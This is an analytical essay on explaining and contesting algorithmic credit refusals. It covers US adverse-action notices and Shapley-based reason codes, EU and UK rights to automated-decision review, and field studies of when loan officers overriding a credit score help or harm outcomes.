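This lender used accurate estimates and the same cut-off for everyone, yet it refused a far larger share of the good borrowers in Group B. Cofone and Strandburg call disparities in error profiles "highly suggestive" of principal-agent problems. Here the disparity comes from the mix of risks in each group, but a careless or biased lender could produce the same figures, so the disparity is weak evidence about a lender's conduct. It is still a good reason to ask the lender for an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg propose a rebuttable presumption, which an honest lender could answer.

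In practice, no real lender could fill in the last three rows, because of selective labels. Cofone and Strandburg give three answers. The first is that a lender that cannot produce an error profile has already failed a minimum standard, which is too harsh because every lender that refuses anyone has this gap. The second is that approval rates by group are visible anyway, but US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, so they would have to estimate it. The third, and strongest, is that a legal mandate would make lenders generate the missing information. A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off, or have experts examine a sample of refusals in depth, and publish its method along with the estimate.

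There is a good case for making lenders disclose their approval rates and their best estimates of error. But even perfect estimates would not help the woman with the confused file, who needs to know why the lender refused her.

### How a lender computes the reasons

An applicant's reason codes depend on what the lender chooses to compare her with. A scorecard might have three factors: payment history, credit use (how much of her available credit she has drawn) and the age of her accounts. More points are better.

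| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average applicant | Shortfall from maximum | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 5 |
| Credit use | 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Account age | 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 125 | 75 | 80 | 30 |

The applicant's main problem depends on whether her score is compared with the maximum or the average. She lost the most points on payment history, where she is 40 below the maximum, and this explains why her score is not perfect. Her score is below average mainly because of credit use, where she is 20 points behind the average applicant, compared with only 5 on payment history.

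The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. Measuring from the maximum would be hard to defend in this example if the lender used it to name a single main reason and the pass mark was near the average.

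Even the two approved methods can disagree. Suppose a strict lender uses the same scorecard with a pass mark of 98, and the people who just pass average 45 points for payment history, 32 for credit use and 22 for account age. Our applicant, with the same record as before, falls short of those averages by 25 points for payment history, 22 for credit use and 7 for account age, so the main reason for her refusal is payment history again.

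With three factors, a lender could list them all, but real systems may have dozens or thousands, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Which factors she hears about then depends on how the lender selects reasons and groups factors. If a model takes three points off for each of ten small facts about a person's spending, a lender that combines them under one reason code has a 30-point reason, while a lender that treats them separately may mention none.

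The choice affects what she does next. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and she needs 15 more points. Raising her score for credit use to the average would add 20 points and get her the loan, while raising her score for payment history to the average would add only 5. She could perhaps pay down a card within months, but old missed payments can stay on a file for years. If the letter named only payment history, she might wait years for a loan she could perhaps have had within months.

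Complex models do not have a column of points to compare. A common substitute is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the people who produced them. The analyst starts with the model's average output for a comparison group, then replaces the group's values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, and records how much each replacement moves the result. Because the order can matter, the analyst averages over every possible order. If *S* is the set of factors already replaced and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output at that stage, then the Shapley value of factor *i* is the average, over all orders, of

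*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

In a scorecard that adds up points, this average is the applicant's points for the factor minus the comparison group's average. With all applicants as the comparison group, the Shapley values in our example are −5, −20 and −5, which together account for her score being 30 points below the average. If the analyst compares her with an imaginary perfect applicant, they are −40, −30 and −10. The more complex method has the same problem as the simple one, because someone still has to choose the comparison group.

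It also creates new problems. Suppose a model subtracts 20 points only from people who have both a new account and heavy credit use. For an applicant with both, compared with someone who has neither, the method assigns −10 points to each factor, even though she could recover all 20 by fixing either one. Analysts must also decide how to handle factors that go together, such as income and occupation. When they replace a person's income, they can draw the new value from everyone or only from people in the same occupation. Some versions of the second approach can assign importance to a factor the model never used. That would be a poor basis for a US notice, because the commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors the system scored.

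Bednarz and Przhedetsky argue in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* that legal rights to an explanation will rarely be useful when a model uses so many features of a person. They are right that four phrases cannot describe such a model, but an applicant can benefit from much less than a full description. If the woman with the mixed-up file reads "delinquent credit obligations", she knows that something is wrong.

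### What a US notice must contain

A US lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell a consumer its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has 30 days to answer. Regulation B bars the lender from saying merely that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

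The lender also may not tick the nearest box on a standard form. If it counts only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". It must name a factor even when the link to repayment is obscure, such as "age of automobile", an example from the commentary. If a policy rule caused an automatic refusal, the lender must name the rule's specific trigger, such as bankruptcy. If an application scores in a grey band and a human reviewer then refuses it, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the review.

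A lender does not have to tell a refused applicant how or why a factor counted against her. The notice can list "length of residence" without saying that two years was too short or how long would have been enough. One of the CFPB's sample letters gives "type of occupation" as a reason. A freelance nurse who received that letter could not tell whether her profession or her freelance status counted against her, and the rule requiring the notice gives her no right to dispute the reason.

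If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a list of the key factors that lowered that score, usually up to four. The CFPB stresses that this list does not replace the lender's own reasons for refusing her. The two lists can differ, because a lender might accept her bureau score but refuse her for insufficient income. The same law lets her get a free copy of her bureau report within 60 days and dispute any errors in it. This is the most valuable right for the woman with the confused file, but it helps much less if an applicant's data are accurate and they think the lender judged them unfairly.

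In 2026 the CFPB changed another part of Regulation B with a final rule, issued on 22 April, that removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cautions that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading.

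The other two main changes concern special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and statements that discourage people from applying for credit. None of the three changes removes the duty to give reasons, so an applicant can still learn that a particular factor counted against her. But if that factor is neutral on its face and mostly excludes people of her ethnic group, the federal bureau no longer treats this as a violation of the Act. That change also weakens the legal pressure to search for fairer models, which Upstart and its monitor argued about, although states can still enforce their own laws.

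### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said his own limit was ten times his wife's. Goldman Sachs issued the card and made the credit decisions. By Hansson's account, customer-service staff could not explain the gap and told him it was just the algorithm. Nissenbaum had described this practice of using the computer as a scapegoat.

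New York's Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Couples who share their money can have very different credit records, for example if one holds the cards and the other is only an authorised user. The department also found that the bank could identify the factors behind the decisions people had complained about.

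The bank could explain the model's decisions to investigators, although its front-line staff had not been able to explain them to customers. The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The law requiring lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions did not help many of the people who complained, because they had been approved. Someone who applies for a card without asking for a particular limit, and accepts the limit she gets, has generally not suffered an "adverse action" and has no right to a statement of reasons.

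The investigation settled whether the bank had broken fair-lending law in its treatment of women, but not whether a lender should count a couple's shared wealth when only one of them has the credit record. Goldman Sachs had made that choice when it designed its process, and the complainants had nobody to discuss it with.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

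For years, these rights had a gap. A credit bureau could say that it only produced a score and left the decision to the bank, while the bank could say that an employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

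The bureau that "played no part in our decision" in the American letter can thus be the decision-maker in Europe. This helps the applicant with the confused file, who can question the company whose data caused the refusal. The ruling helps less when a lender combines the bureau's score with much other evidence, because the lender may then not draw strongly on the score, and the Court did not set a percentage for how much weight counts as drawing strongly.

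A second ruling, in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025, dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her creditworthiness automatically. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

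A statement such as "15 more points for credit use would have brought you to the pass mark of 60" avoids some of the trouble with reason codes, because it needs no comparison with an average or perfect applicant. The lender still has to decide which change to mention, and could pick one the applicant cannot make. But such a statement is easier to check than a list of reasons, because an auditor can change the data and run the model again.

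The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. Cofone and Strandburg cite this as an example of disclosure to an independent body, which they recommend where full publication would do harm. The process is slow for the applicant. The Austrian case, which concerned a phone contract, reached the Court in 2022 and took a long time to end.

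In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the start of Article 22. The new text would set out when a company may decide solely by automated means, and would add that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for lenders to justify full automation. The proposal keeps the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. Lenders have to follow the existing text until the Parliament and Council adopt the proposal.

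### New EU rules for credit

The EU's new consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026 and gives borrowers a more direct route to an explanation and a review. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also express her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

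A lender can avoid Article 22 by showing that a person made a real contribution to the decision. Because the directive uses the word "involves", an applicant refused by a loan officer who had a score on the screen has the same right to a review under it as one refused by a computer alone. She also deals directly with the lender, which can change the outcome, so she does not have to prove how much weight a credit bureau's score carried.

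The directive doesn't entitle her to credit, and the reviewer may look at the same data, apply the same cut-off and refuse her again. The directive covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages or loans to businesses. Because it is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law, and applicants in countries that are late may find the right hard to enforce.

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. When a decision based on a high-risk credit system seriously affects someone, Article 86 requires the lender, as the system's deployer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if that person asks. An amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, a refused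 applicant may not be able to rely on it before then.

Even afterwards, Article 86 may add little for a consumer, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It should matter more to people outside the directive, such as those refused a mortgage. It also applies only if the lender's model counts as AI, which a traditional scorecard may not. The Act's requirements for human oversight inside the lender are separate from what an applicant can demand.

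### The United Kingdom after the 2025 reform

Bednarz and Przhedetsky note that British lenders have traditionally not had to give reasons for refusing a loan, even if the applicant asks, although they must name any credit reference agency they consulted. The applicant can then check that agency's file for errors, but the lender need not say which entry affected the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR and relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions. A company using ordinary personal data no longer needs one of the three old justifications for these decisions and can rely on most of the usual legal grounds for processing data. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, have a human intervene and contest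 the result.

This gives a refused applicant some leverage, since a lender can hardly hold a useful review without discussing why it refused her. But "information about" a decision is vaguer than a list of principal reasons, and the safeguards cover only decisions with no *meaningful* human involvement. She keeps them if a reviewer approved the computer's answer without considering her application, but she would have to find out that he did so. A British applicant can therefore have fewer rights against a careful human decision than against an automatic one, whereas the EU directive grants a review in both cases.

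Both systems provide a right to human intervention without a rule for when the reviewer should depart from the score. A lender can comply by appointing someone with the authority to change the result, and leave that person to decide whether the applicant's story about a namesake, a late employer or a closed street is a good enough reason to change it.

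## What happens when loan officers can overrule a score

A right to human review does little for refused applicants unless reviewers correct more of the score's mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have tested this in lending using different comparisons. Some studies compare a loan officer's decisions with an algorithm's when each decides alone. Others show the officer the algorithm's recommendation and let her change it. An officer who does worse than the algorithm on her own could still improve its decisions if she has information it lacks and changes only the decisions which that information affects.

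### Underwriters against an algorithm in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analyses an experiment at a US car lender that randomly assigned applications to its human underwriters or to an algorithm that did their whole job. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. No one in the experiment overrode a score, so it measures the gain from replacing underwriters, not from limiting their power to overrule a score.

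*Human vs. Machine* (2020), an earlier draft of the study, describes a lender that buys subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records, from car dealers. A dealer sends each application to several lenders at once and sells the loan to the best bidder. From the end of 2012, an application to this lender had an even chance of going to a person or to the algorithm, and either could reject it or bid for it by setting an interest rate and a purchase price. Dealers and borrowers did not know about the experiment, which produced about 140,000 loans.

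In the draft's figures, profit rose from 26.4% of the money invested to 29.1%. The default rate fell from 23.5% to 21.9%, even though the algorithm charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest. Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit, but the relative gain in profit was nearly as large, at 9.5%, on loans whose full term had passed. The algorithm also produced about as many loans as the underwriters did, so lending less does not explain its results. The researchers could not see rejected applications, so they cannot tell whether the underwriters and the algorithm turned away different applicants.

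In this study, the underwriters and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones, even though lenders often argue that people are most useful with complicated borrowers. Among borrowers with a below-median credit score, above-median debt for their income and a past bankruptcy, the algorithm's profit was 20.8% higher.

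The way the lender paid its underwriters may be part of the explanation. They earned a monthly commission and could buy a loan only by winning the dealer's auction. A low interest rate makes a bid more attractive, and the lender bears the cost of underpricing much later. Default rates were about the same for the first 18 months and differed only from two years onwards, long after the lender had paid the commission.

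The most suspicious pattern was that the underwriters' loans bunched at exactly 125% of the car's value, the level above which the lender's policy restricted high-risk borrowers' loans. At that level, the underwriters' borrowers were 18 percentage points more likely than the algorithm's to have been bankrupt before, and their default rate was 8.2 points higher. The underwriters were following the rule but still making many of the loans that presumably worried the lender.

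Jansen and colleagues read these results as evidence of conflicting interests and of people's limited ability to analyse complex cases. They cannot say how much each contributed, because the lender never varied the underwriters' pay. The underwriters' low bids did not win them noticeably more loans overall, which is hard to explain if they bid low to win loans. A lender could reasonably respond by using the algorithm, but it could also try changing the commission.

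### Suppliers who could adjust the score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders keep an algorithm but can depart from it more easily. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later (trade credit). All subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network gives each customer a score and a recommended credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer.

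Suppliers without the slider could also override the algorithm, so the experiment compares easier overrides with harder ones. On average, lenders in the sample departed from the recommended limit by 62%, though some needed a manager's permission and many had to put the platform's report in the loan file. Moving the slider changed the figure in that report, so an employee could set a different limit and still have the right paperwork. After the slider was introduced, suppliers who had it increased their departures from the algorithm by 18% more than the others did.

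Suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger fall in payment defaults. "Default" here means any bill that became up to 30 days overdue, which is a milder event than in the car study. But the suppliers' bills also became less likely to end up with a collection agency, which suggests that the improvement went beyond punctuality. The suppliers did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, moving credit from the customers with the safest scores towards some with lower ones. On average they chose well which low-scoring customers to trust, and that choice is effectively a low-side override.

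The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference to payment by listed companies or by private ones that had accounts. This is some of the best evidence for the value of soft information, but it also shows that the value can be limited. A supplier hears things from a customer that never reach a database. For example, one customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms" from the start. When a company publishes enough about itself, though, the algorithm may already have most of what the supplier knows.

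The slider made payment performance worse for customers that many suppliers were competing for. The network predicted only payment, but suppliers could also consider sales, and may have sensibly accepted late payment in return for a big order. Suppliers with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, but this figure covers all of a supplier's customers, so it does not prove that the extra orders came from the contested ones.

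The researchers had only two months of outcomes, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. They also had to infer how people used the slider from the amounts lent, because the platform did not save the adjustments. This missing record is also a problem for lenders. If a customer asks why its credit limit fell, the file contains a report with a lower number and no sign that anyone changed it.

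### When the algorithm's reasons conflict

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on when people should overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about applicants and whether they could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, although the size of the gain depended on these conditions.

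The algorithm was already very accurate, and Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which people caught its mistakes. They were best at this when the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other. For instance, an algorithm might recommend refusing a woman a loan and list her steady income as a strength but her regular large deposits as a warning sign. If the deposits are her salary, the algorithm has made a mistake. An evaluator who sees both factors can check for this, but the recommendation alone would give them no reason to.

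Showing evaluators the rationale made them better at choosing when to disagree with the score, though they did not disagree much more often. They refused fewer good applicants, and approvals that ended in default did not rise significantly. Lu did not give a figure for either effect in the interview.

According to *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of deciding differed more from its own, but the joint decisions were no better. Lu adds that too much disagreement made them worse. To see why, suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 applications right and three reviewers check its work.

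| Reviewer | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides a few cases | 8 | 6 | 2 | 94 |
| Overrides many cases | 40 | 8 | 32 | 66 |

The reviewer who overrides 40 cases corrects more of the algorithm's mistakes than her colleague who overrides eight, but she also does far more harm. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a reviewer must be right in more than half of her overrides to do more good than harm. A reviewer who picked cases at random from this set would be right one time in ten.

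### A lender that brought its loan officers back

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after reading the system's recommendation. The lender brought people back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge to cover high risks. It also faced more competition and wanted to reach businesses for which soft information was likely to matter.

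*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of each of 18,490 loans that the lender's officers approved in 2024 with the terms the system had recommended. Profits across the three periods would be weak evidence about the officers, because the rules, the market and the staff all changed. The system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend a decision, an amount, an interest rate and a repayment period. The lender then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, sets the final terms and writes down her reasons.

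The officers approved larger loans than the system recommended, averaging 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947, and charged less interest, 14.5% instead of 18.2%. The lender made an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, 8.6% more than the estimated 12,109 it would have made on the system's terms. The average gain was small relative to the amount lent, at 0.21 yuan per 100, and the officers' changes lowered the profit on about 43% of loans.

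Nobody observed what would have happened on the system's terms, so Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default and would have borrowed less in proportion to the smaller limit. The second assumption matters a good deal because much of the officers' advantage comes from lending more. A smaller loan might also have been easier to repay, or a more expensive one harder, and some borrowers might have gone to a competitor. The study doesn't cover high-side overrides, in which officers refuse applicants the system approves, because the lender may not keep records of applications it rejects, though staff told the researchers that these overrides are rare.

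The study is more informative about when officers do well. They did better when their notes recorded help from the borrower's family or explained an odd-looking cash flow, and worse when they came from the same hometown as the borrower. They also did worse when they had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, which was displayed to everyone on a large screen in the meeting room. On 1 July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on how their loans turned out as well as how many they approved. The table gives the estimated effect of several circumstances before and after that change, in yuan of profit per 100 yuan lent.

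| Circumstance | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer decides during the busiest hours | 0.00* | −0.60 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

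After July, information about family support became more valuable and hometown ties did much less damage. This fits the idea that officers use soft information more carefully when they have to answer for defaults. But officers who were behind in approvals or deciding at the busiest times did even worse than before. Since the new policy applied to everyone at once, something else that changed in the second half of the year could have contributed. The circumstances that Chen and colleagues measured also leave most of the variation in what officers added or lost unexplained. Each of their basic models tests one circumstance, and none accounts for more than 2.4% of that variation.

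### Trusting the score too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Even a diligent reviewer can develop it when mistakes are rare. If checking a file properly takes ten minutes and the score is wrong in one file out of ten, she finds a mistake every 100 minutes on average. If the score is wrong in one file out of a hundred, finding a mistake takes almost 17 hours. With a queue of applicants waiting, she will probably stop looking and miss the rare serious mistake.

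In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to argue that as an AI gets better, the people working with it have less reason to make an effort, so a very good algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. He tested the theory with 181 professional recruiters reading CVs, so it applies to lending only by analogy. But it suggests a problem for lenders that defend a score by citing both its accuracy and the people who check it, because those people may check less carefully when the score is more accurate.

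People can also trust an algorithm too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when following it would lead to better results, and it is especially likely after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Selective labels give a loan officer a skewed view of these mistakes, because she hears when a florist the score approved goes bankrupt, but never when a florist it refused would have repaid. She may conclude that the score is too lenient even when its strictness is the bigger problem.

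One officer in Zhejiang told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". The study found lower profits when officers asked borrowers for hard data the system had already processed, and Chen and colleagues treat such requests as a sign of aversion. That is plausible, but an officer might equally ask for a bank statement because something about the case looks wrong. Their other measure, whether the borrower has loans elsewhere, really measures how complex the case is. It had the largest effect of any circumstance they tested, so the result may have as much to do with difficult cases as with distrust.

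### Discrimination with and without discretion

An officer's preference for applicants from her own town costs the lender money, but it would be unfair even if it cost nothing. The Zhejiang lender assigns applications at random, so an applicant gets an officer from the same town only by luck.

Researchers distinguish two sources of bias in loan officers' decisions. An officer has a preference-based bias if she favours one group even when she thinks both groups are equally risky, and a belief-based bias if she favours it because she thinks it is safer, whether or not she is right. Evidence about repayment can correct a mistaken belief, but it gives an officer no reason to drop a preference. *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, a study of repeat decisions at a microlender, found both biases among the people who granted loans, and both favoured women. One lender is not enough to generalise from, but the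 result is a reason not to assume which group an officer's discretion will hurt.

Taking decisions away from officers stops them from favouring some applicants. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Bartlett and co-authors as evidence that financial technology companies discriminate less in lending. Yet the 2025 audit by Coots and colleagues examined a platform where no person intervened in approval or pricing, and women there still paid too much for the risk they posed. A model trained on officers' past decisions, as Massachusetts alleged Earnest's was, can also reproduce their preferences after they have stopped making the decisions.

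*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of a related microloan experiment, reports that human involvement reduced defaults compared with the machine alone when evaluators had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. Having both also made them rethink the cases, and gender gaps shrank. Evaluators connected new facts with ones they had overlooked that could correct the machine's mistakes.

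But accurate overrides can make lending less equal. Suppose a score refuses 40 of 100 applicants from one district and 50 of 100 from another. The loan officers live in the first district and learn something reassuring about ten of the people refused there but only two of those refused in the other. They approve all 12, and all 12 repay. Refusals fall to 30 and 48, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 18, because the officers had far more soft information about their neighbours.

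### What reviewers do in German banks

Experiments simplify the reviewer's job. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied what the job involves in German consumer lending by holding a round table with 13 experts and then interviewing 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. They did not watch anyone decide a case, so their evidence is what participants said happens.

The banks' systems give recommendations as traffic lights. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means she should refuse it. Yellow means the system has no clear answer, and the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently. This is a sensible way to ration the analyst's time, but the analyst sees only the kinds of doubtful cases that the system's designers anticipated. If the system wrongly shows red,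 the application goes no further unless the adviser notices the mistake.

Advisers sometimes notice that the system has misjudged an applicant, usually because the applicant's circumstances do not fit the form. One described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another bank employee recalled parents on parental leave whose home loan a colleague had processed entirely by hand. These are strong cases for an override, because the missing fact is specific and anyone can check it. Someone with the same problem who applies online may have no adviser to tell and nowhere on the form to explain it.

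Other uses of discretion are harder to defend. An adviser said that colleagues in the credit department might turn down a sound business because an earlier customer in the same industry had defaulted. A researcher who studies finance had heard of a lender that refuses a loan if the employee has a bad gut feeling, even when everything looks good on paper. Selective labels also hide the mistakes in these high-side overrides, because the lender never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer could follow a worthless hunch for her entire career and see only that the loans she made were repaid.

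Some employees also misunderstood the system they were supposed to check. They called it AI, while managers explained that it followed rules the bank had written. Employees who think the system has learned from millions of cases may trust its result over their own judgment, instead of asking which rule produced a red light and whether that rule makes sense for the applicant.

Züger and colleagues list several other influences on reviewers, including what the bank rewards and how it treats mistakes. Reviewers have an incentive to take risks if their bonus depends on loan volume, and to be cautious if it depends on accurate forecasts. An employee who has the authority to help the man with the severance payment may still prefer to follow the system, because she fears serious consequences if her exception goes wrong and isn't held responsible for the system's mistakes.

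### Why the results differ

The car underwriters did worse than an algorithm, while the suppliers and the microloan evaluators improved on one. These results are compatible because the underwriters had to decide every case without an algorithm's help, while the others could accept most of the recommendations they saw. But people who can see a recommendation do not always improve it, and the Zhejiang officers failed to do so on 43% of their loans.

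The result depends largely on whether the person has information the model lacks. The suppliers dealt with their customers regularly, and the Zhejiang officers talked to each applicant. The car underwriters worked mostly from the application, and any extra information came from dealers, who wanted to sell a car. When people only reweigh the recorded data, they tend to do worse than the model. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Liu (2022) of another Chinese small-business lender, whose officers used fewer facts than a machine-learning model, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. The advantage of soft information can shrink as lenders find ways to record it.

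Information helps the lender only if the person using it has a reason to use it well. A commission on this month's loans rewards an underwriter for being optimistic, while a supplier that gives credit to a bad customer loses its own money. The authority to override is not necessarily harmful in itself. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that giving human advisers at a European savings bank the final say over an AI's investment advice did not lower its quality. Investment advice is a different business, but the result suggests that human discretion alone did not cause the harm in car lending.

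Overrides help when reviewers save them for applications with a checkable sign of trouble, such as a missing fact or two conflicting factors. The main practical lesson of the microloan experiments is that a bank can make those signs easier to find by showing reviewers the reasons for the model's score. But if the explanation names the wrong factors, a reviewer may find a contradiction that isn't in the model or miss a real one.

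These studies mostly measure success by profit and repayment, which are poor guides to whether a decision was fair. The Zhejiang lender recovers its money from almost everyone, partly because its collectors may contact a debtor's relatives, friends and business partners to shame him into paying. A loan recovered this way can be as profitable as one the borrower repays comfortably. Refusing a good applicant lowers profit only by the interest she would have paid, however much the refusal harms her. Profit is also the same whether an officer refuses a risky loan because she found a false invoice or because she dislikes the applicant's accent, though only the false invoice is a reason the applicant ought to accept.

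## Moral arguments for keeping a human decision-maker

Experiments on overrides measure whether human reviewers improve a lender's results. Some arguments for keeping a human decision-maker would hold even if reviewers never improved results, because they concern how a lender should treat the people it judges.

An invented case makes these arguments easier to test. A bus driver applies for a small loan, and his credit file lists three missed payments from last spring. He missed them because he spent nine weeks in hospital and his sick pay ran out. He has since caught up. The lender's data doesn't include his hospital stay. The lender refuses him because its model estimates his risk of default at 14%, above the 10% cut-off.

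Suppose a credit score gives a 14% chance of default to a man who missed payments while he was in hospital. If people who miss payments only because of an illness, and then recover, default just 5% of the time, the score overstates his risk, and knowing about the hospital stay would improve the forecast. But illness may return so often, and use up so much of people's savings, that they do default 14% of the time. In that case the score is right, and anyone who still wants the lender to treat him differently needs a reason other than accuracy.

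### Judging a person on their own case

A common complaint about scoring is that it judges people by what others have done. The argument is that people deserve a decision on the merits of their own case, and a model cannot give them one because it can assess them only by how people with similar records behaved, so a human has to decide.

Binns (2022) defends a version of this argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2019) had already argued that this idea contradicts "individual fairness", a standard in machine learning under which similar people should get similar results. A lender that refuses everyone with three missed payments treats similar records alike, which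 is what the driver objects to.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the strongest reply in *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that even judgements that seem to rest only on observing one person depend on generalising from others. If a loan officer approves the driver after hearing about the hospital, she has moved him from the class of people who miss three payments to the smaller class who miss them because of an illness and then catch up. If she also finds him sincere, she is relying on her experience of other people who seemed sincere.

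This reply is hard to resist in lending, because a loan depends on what someone will do. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in judicial decisions draw their authority from patterns in populations, which makes them incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Her argument has more force in a theft trial, where the court can ask what the defendant did, than in a bank. No past event could settle whether the driver will repay, so the lender has to generalise somehow.

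The people who built the model chose its variables before the driver applied, and they did not include hospital stays. An officer can hear a fact that nobody planned for and recognise that it matters. The driver can still reasonably ask for a decision-maker who is open to such facts, even though the officer will generalise from them too.

### Someone who can change their mind

Suppose the driver writes to the lender that his missed payments should not count against him because he was too ill to open his post. If no one can consider his letter, he has a different complaint from being lumped in with others. Someone who loses an important opportunity should be able to object, and an objection is worth making only if somebody can consider it and change the decision on its merits. A scoring model cannot do this, because it will produce the same 14% from the same data however often the lender runs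 it, so the lender must provide a person who can.

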